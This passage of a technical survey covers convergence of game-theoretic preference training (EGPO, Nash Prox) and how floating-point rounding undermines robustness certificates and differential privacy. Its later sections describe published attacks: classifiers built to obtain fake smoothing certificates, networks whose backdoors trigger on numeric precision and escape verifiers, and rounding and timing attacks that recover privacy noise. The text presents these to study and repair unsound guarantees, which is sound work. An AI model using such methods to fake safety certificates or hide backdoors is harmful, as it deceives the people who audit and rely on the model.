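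An extragradient step takes a trial Euler step, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to make the real move from the starting point. In the game xy, the continuous dynamics only circle the equilibrium. The trial step moves ahead in the direction of rotation, so the gradient there turns the real move slightly inwards. This inward turn, which the continuous dynamics lack, makes the method converge for any step size h below 1.

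A proximal-point step is an implicit Euler step, and repeating it converges here for every step size h. For policies, each step requires solving another game with an added penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The extragradient method approximates this step by estimating its end point.

Optimistic methods avoid the extra gradient computation by using earlier gradients to predict the next one. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that the last policy converges in zero-sum games under an optimistic version of multiplicative weights. Convergence is much slower when each player sees only the payoff of its own choice. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound of order T^(−1/4) after T rounds for that case, so halving the bound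 takes 16 times as many rounds.

### Extragradient Preference Optimization

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine extragradient steps with the KL penalty. Their theorem covers a policy that stores a separate score θ(y) for every response, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ(y)). Each update first computes trial scores

θ_trial(y) = θ(y) + h (P(y ≻ π) − β(θ(y) − θ_ref(y)))

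It then repeats the calculation from the original scores, with the trial policy in place of π in the win rate. After n updates, the expected KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the policy is at most

(1 − hβ)ⁿ × (KL at the start) + 4σ² ln(3Y)/β

Here Y is the number of possible responses and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the noise in the estimated win rates. The noise must average zero, be independent between responses and rarely be large. The step size h can be at most 1/(β + 2Y + 1).

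With β = 0.1 and the largest permitted h, the first term shrinks tenfold in about 160 updates for three responses and about 46 million for a million responses. Language models have far more possible responses, so the bound gives no useful rate for them.

The noise term does not depend on h, so smaller steps do not reduce it. If each win rate comes from a single comparison, σ² is 1/4, and the noise term is about 22 for three responses and β = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response, and every update needs that many twice.

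To train a neural network, Zhou and colleagues rewrite each update as a gradient step on a loss similar to DPO's. This avoids solving a separate optimization problem at every update, which earlier methods did only approximately. The update and the gradient step are equivalent only if the responses being compared are drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Most random strings of tokens are meaningless, so their implementation samples from the current model at a high temperature instead.

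Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using another model's judgments as the true preferences. For each method, they selected the two of ten checkpoints with the highest win rates against the base model.

| Method | Win rate against base model | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77% | |
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | 73% | 53–56% |
| Online mirror descent (no extragradient step) | 72–73% | 56–58% |
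| Magnetic preference optimization | 70–72% | 51–53% |

The gains are consistent, but they aren't evidence that the last policy converges, because EGPO's selected checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8. The evidence for convergence comes from small simulated games with exact win rates, where EGPO's error fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts. Its advantage was largest at β = 0.01. With stronger penalties, the method without the extragradient step did about as well, as in the game xy.

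Zhou and colleagues also describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive, because magnetic preference optimization beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the base model. Both methods beat the base model, however, so these results do not form a cycle. All the trained models can be ranked so that each beats every model below it. Even a cycle between models would not prove that preferences between single responses are cyclic, just as dice can beat one another in a cycle although the numbers on their faces have an ordinary order.

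### Nash Prox

A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies self-play for more general parametrizations. It assumes that the policy changes by at most G per unit change in its parameters, and that the gradient is large, as measured by a constant m, whenever the policy is far from the best response to itself. These conditions hold for a table of scores and for certain well-behaved parametrizations, with an added error if the model class is too small.

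Plain self-play then converges if βm ≥ G². This condition does not involve the step size, so taking smaller steps cannot make it hold. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether convergence requires the condition or only their proof does. In small experiments with a weak penalty, however, the error of plain self-play did not fall steadily.

The proximal-point method removes the condition. In each round, it adds a second penalty, 1/h times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, and solves the resulting game approximately by self-play. The total penalty strength is β + 1/h, which is large enough if h is small. After k rounds, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium is at most

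(1 + βh/2)^(−k) × (KL at the start) + 2e/β²

where e measures how inexactly the program solves each round. With β = 0.1 and h = 10, six rounds reduce the first term tenfold, but the second term is 200e.

With noisy comparisons, the theorem requires batches that grow during training. With a single prompt and a table of scores, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons. With many prompts and a more general parametrization, it takes about 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

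The practical version, Nash Prox, penalizes distance from a moving average of the network's past parameters instead of solving separate rounds, and the theorem does not cover this. In simulated games with neural-network policies, Nash Prox had the lowest error of all the methods, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilize training.

Tiapkin and colleagues also trained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and had a separate, larger model judge the results. Nash Prox won 94.3 percent of the time against the starting model, 53.4 percent against an online version of DPO and 56.3 percent against plain self-play, each with a margin of error of at most 1.7 points. They left out EGPO and Nash-MD, whose existing code would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

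The language-model results only partly match the theory. Online DPO diverged in the simulated games, since it isn't designed to find the equilibrium, but in the language-model experiment it beat plain self-play 52.8 percent of the time. The judge's preferences may have been close enough to a single ranking that cycles hardly mattered.

### An opponent that exploits the steps

A learner that takes finite steps can also lose to an opponent that knows its update rule. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games against a class of learners that includes multiplicative weights. It proves that the opponent's total reward equals its reward against the continuous-time version of the learner plus a nonnegative discretization gap.

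For example, consider a game in which the learner and the opponent each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins if the choices match. The learner uses multiplicative weights with h = 0.1 and starts with equal probabilities. The opponent first plays heads, which raises the learner's probability of heads to 52.5 percent. The opponent then plays tails, which wins with probability 52.5 percent and returns the learner to equal probabilities. Over 1,000 rounds, repeating this cycle gives the opponent about 12.5 more wins than even play. In continuous time, the opponent's reward depends only on the learner's initial and final states, so the opponent gains nothing from a cycle that returns the learner to its starting point.

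Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in a random game, with high probability, some alternating strategy gains at least a constant times hT against the learner over T rounds, where h is the step size. For three choices per player, the constant is at most about one in a million, although the gain in the example is far larger than this minimum. Smaller steps reduce the learner's loss to such a strategy but make it slower to abandon bad choices, which can add a loss proportional to 1/h. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√T, which gives a total loss proportional to √T.

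In ordinary self-play, the opponent is a copy of the model and does not plan ahead in this way. The result is more relevant to a model that keeps learning from comparisons submitted by outsiders, who could choose them strategically.

### Decreasing steps

A discrete training algorithm can inherit convergence from the continuous dynamics if its step sizes shrink during training. The usual requirements, the Robbins-Monro conditions, are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets training continue for unlimited simulated time, and the second limits the accumulated discretization error and noise.

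Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, prove that discrete updates converge in zero-sum games where each player sees only part of the state. Each update moves a policy a fraction of the way towards an improved one. If these fractions satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. The proof also requires exact improvement steps, enough exploration, and limits on the noise and on the difference between the discrete and continuous updates.

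Decreasing the step size can't make the players converge if the continuous dynamics don't. In the game xy with step size 1/n at step n, the distance from the equilibrium levels off at 1.92 times its starting value and the players keep circling. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) proves that the last action converges when players see only noisy pairwise comparisons. The proof covers only ordinal potential games, where every player's preferences agree with one common function, and no such function exists when preferences are cyclic.

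With the penalty β = 0.1, the continuous dynamics of the game xy converge. Discrete updates with step sizes of 1/n also converge, but very slowly. After n steps the distance from equilibrium is proportional to n^(−0.1), so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps. With a constant step size of 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 460 steps. Step sizes proportional to n^(−0.6) also satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions and give much faster convergence than step sizes of 1/n, but the theorem of Escudie and colleagues gives no convergence rate for any choice of step sizes. In the longest version of one of their test games, an opponent could still gain 0.68 against the final policies, in a game worth about 4.9.

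## Robustness certificates in rounded arithmetic

Rounding alone can break a guarantee, even for a program that takes no time steps. The best-studied cases involve image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can alter a classifier's answer, and the changed image is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a radius R alters the answer for a given image. The size of a change is usually its Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A change of size 1 could raise one value from 0 to 1 or alter 100 values by 0.1 each.

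### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify large networks because it only needs to run them. Its standard theorem comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program works as follows:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and classify the noisy image. Repeat this with fresh noise, for example 100,000 times.
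2. Take the class with the most votes.
3. Compute from the votes a lower bound p on the probability of that class under noise.
4. If p exceeds 1/2, certify the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original network (the base classifier) gives most often under noise.

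The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it must hold for the worst one. Changing the image by δ shifts the distribution of noisy images by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning class probability p before the shift, the one whose probability for that class falls most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it gives that class probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is below R.

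Suppose σ = 0.5 and the winning class gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. If its true probability were exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. But the vote share in a sample may be higher than the true probability, so Cohen and colleagues use a lower confidence bound that is too high at most 0.1 percent of the time. The certificate therefore has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong because of sampling error. Here the bound is 0.989, which reduces the radius to 1.145. With 99 votes out of 100, the radius would be only 0.67.

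Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 samples the same label, the radius is at most 3.81σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, Cohen and colleagues classified 49 percent of test images correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, and certifying each image took 110 seconds.

### Why rounded noise breaks the proof

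With exact numbers, every noisy version of one image is also a possible noisy version of any other. But a computer can produce only finitely many noise values, and it rounds the result when it adds one to a pixel value. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. A pixel value of 0 with noise 0.0123 becomes 0.0123. A pixel value of 0.824 cannot become 0.0123, because noise of −0.812 gives 0.012, noise of −0.811 gives 0.013, and the computer can't store a noise value between those two. A single noisy value can therefore be enough to identify the original pixel value.

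Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier whose answer depends on rounding in floating point, the format in which computers usually store fractions. It subtracts 210/255 from a noisy value, adds it back and answers 1 if the result is unchanged. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1. In floating point, with noise of σ = 0.5, it is 1 for practically all noisy versions of 210/255 but only 46 percent of noisy versions of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore gives different answers at these two points, which are 0.82 apart. The standard procedure nevertheless certifies that its answer is constant within a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, or 1.26 with a cruder confidence bound.

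The problem is worse for whole images. With σ = 1, for any pixel value of at least 5/255, there is another value within 2/255 that could not have produced at least 1 percent of the first value's noisy versions. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs, has 3,072 values per image. If half of them are at least 5/255 and each of those is changed to such a nearby value, a noisy version of the original image has a chance of at most 0.0000002 of also being a possible noisy version of the changed one. Exact noise would keep the total variation distance between the distributions of the two images' noisy versions below about 0.17, but with rounded noise it is almost 1. The base classifier's votes on one image then carry almost no information about its votes on the other unless the classifier is known to behave well, which the theorem does not assume.

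Voráček and Hein also built a classifier that stores 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard procedure certifies it as correct on all of them with radius 3, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to get fake certificates on a leaked test set. They found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones on ordinary networks.

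### A disputed attack on smoothing

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images on models without specially built weights. Their search moves an image towards the decision boundary until it reaches the edge of the certified radius, then tries neighboring floating-point values. It succeeded against linear classifiers, neural network verifiers and randomized smoothing. For linear classifiers, the violations were often in the last stored digits, and far fewer remained when they rigorously bounded the size of the change to the image.

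Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result for smoothing. They object that the attack counted a changed majority vote as a success without checking that the votes differed by more than chance. The attack also tried many candidates per image, which makes a lucky result more likely. Jin and colleagues acknowledge not studying how their success rate relates to the method's permitted failure probability. Their success rate fell at least fourfold with 10,000 votes instead of 100. This fits the objection, since more votes reduce sampling error but not rounding error. The constructed classifiers are therefore much stronger evidence that smoothing is unsound in floating point.

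### Drawing noise from a grid

Voráček and Hein's repair rounds the noisy image to multiples of 1/255, within a wide fixed range, before the network receives it. This rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Each noisy pixel then has finitely many possible values, and the program computes their probabilities in advance to high precision. It uses a random 64-bit integer to draw each pixel's value instead of adding floating-point noise. Over 100,000 noisy ImageNet-sized images, the probability that any draw differs from an ideal one is below four in a million. In the example above, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

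The table gives the time to certify one image, using 100,000 votes on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Standard | Repaired, noise reused | Repaired, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.7 s |
| ImageNet | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the same noise for every image keeps each certificate valid, but several may then fail together. In Voráček and Hein's main comparison on CIFAR-10, the share of images certified at a given radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The method needs a reliable source of random bits and is designed for inputs that lie on a grid, as pixels do. For other inputs, the program can first round to a grid and then reduce the radius by the distance the input moved.

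Rounding inside the network needs no separate treatment, because the base classifier can be any function, including the one that a 16-bit network computes. But if a developer certifies a network at 32 bits and deploys it at 16 bits, the certificate does not cover the deployed network, because it is a different classifier.

### Interval arithmetic for exact verifiers

Exact verifiers analyze the network's weights and either prove that an image is robust or find a counterexample. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) got one such verifier, MIPVerify, to issue false certificates. They darkened a test image until the verifier could barely certify it, then searched for tiny changes to the image that would make rounding errors change the network's answer.

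Interval arithmetic protects a verifier from rounding errors. It replaces each number with two stored numbers that enclose it, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. If a program computes a radius this way, the lower end is safe to certify. When Jin and colleagues did this for random linear classifiers, their attack stopped succeeding. Subtracting a fixed safety margin is not enough, because rounding error depends on how large the numbers are and how many operations the program performs.

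The network's own rounding is a separate problem because its effect depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an interval calculated in one order may therefore exclude the result the network gets in another. They built networks that use such sums to detect the precision or the order of operations and then misbehave. One classified 98 percent of handwritten digits correctly on a graphics processor when given ten images at a time, but only 0.1 percent when given one at a time.

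Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed some of these backdoors. Interval methods are sound for a deployed network if they follow its exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This is practical only when the deployed program always uses the same order, and programs on parallel hardware often don't.

### Certificates at 32 and 16 bits

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) deals with both kinds of rounding. Its method builds on a fast certificate for exact arithmetic. Let the margin be the gap between the winning class's score and another class's, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for the margin. The image is robust within radius R if every margin exceeds LR.

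In floating point no such L exists, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and requires

margin > LR + E

where E bounds the combined effect of rounding at the image itself and at any other input within R. The method also checks that no number can become too large to store. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for four of Murray's six models, run at 32 bits.

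| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case E | E tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

For the last column, the program also runs the network at 64 bits to measure part of the rounding error. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large mainly because the inputs are large relative to the radius. A network of the same design lost 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters. Certification takes milliseconds per input. The earlier verifier ERAN, in its own 32-bit mode, certified almost nothing on four of five image models. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

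The sound method loses no certificates at 64 bits but certifies nothing at 16 bits. In the standard 16-bit format, one operation can have a relative error of up to 1/2,048. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 terms, so the worst-case errors can total 150 percent, and the bounds become useless once the total reaches 100 percent. Sums of 256 terms reach that limit in bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products at 32 bits, and Murray proposes modeling this to obtain useful certificates.

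General-purpose program verifiers can analyze the floating-point code directly, but they are not yet a reliable alternative. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 problems. In its best configuration, the most successful verifier, CBMC, got 375 right and 69 wrong, and left the rest undecided. Another, PeSCo, wrongly reported at least ten false properties as true, whichever configuration was used.

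### Constructed failures and failures in use

Murray's experiments show that the risk of false certificates depends heavily on who supplies the weights. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none for certified test images at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then added 1,000,000 to the value of every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and adjusted the next layer to cancel the addition. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 test images, and for 24 of them the search found an adversarial example within the certified radius. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network invalidated at least 7.9 percent of its certificates. An exact-arithmetic certificate is therefore reasonable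 evidence about a network that a developer trained normally at 32 bits, but weak evidence about one from an untrusted supplier.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. Jia and Rinard mention earlier reports that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks. There is little evidence from deployments, since Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system with certified robustness as of 2022.

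### Rounded noise in differential privacy

Rounding had already broken privacy proofs in deployed software. In the strict form of differential privacy, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of exp(ε). Programs typically achieve this by adding random noise to a statistic. If rounding makes an output possible with one version of the record and impossible with the other, no finite ε is large enough, and seeing that output reveals which version was used.

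Mironov demonstrated this in 2012 for Laplace noise, as *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) recounts. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to normally distributed noise. It worked against the noise generators in NumPy, PyTorch and the Go language, and against private training with Opacus, Facebook's privacy library. The privacy proof for such training covers its finite steps but assumes exact noise. Researchers carried out these attacks, and the Opacus developers proposed a fix after learning of them.

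The usual fix is to draw noise from a discrete distribution, which *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) also recommends. Google's privacy libraries do this and round the result to a fixed grid. But Jin and colleagues found that some discrete generators take longer to produce larger noise, so someone who can time the program can estimate the noise and subtract it from the output.
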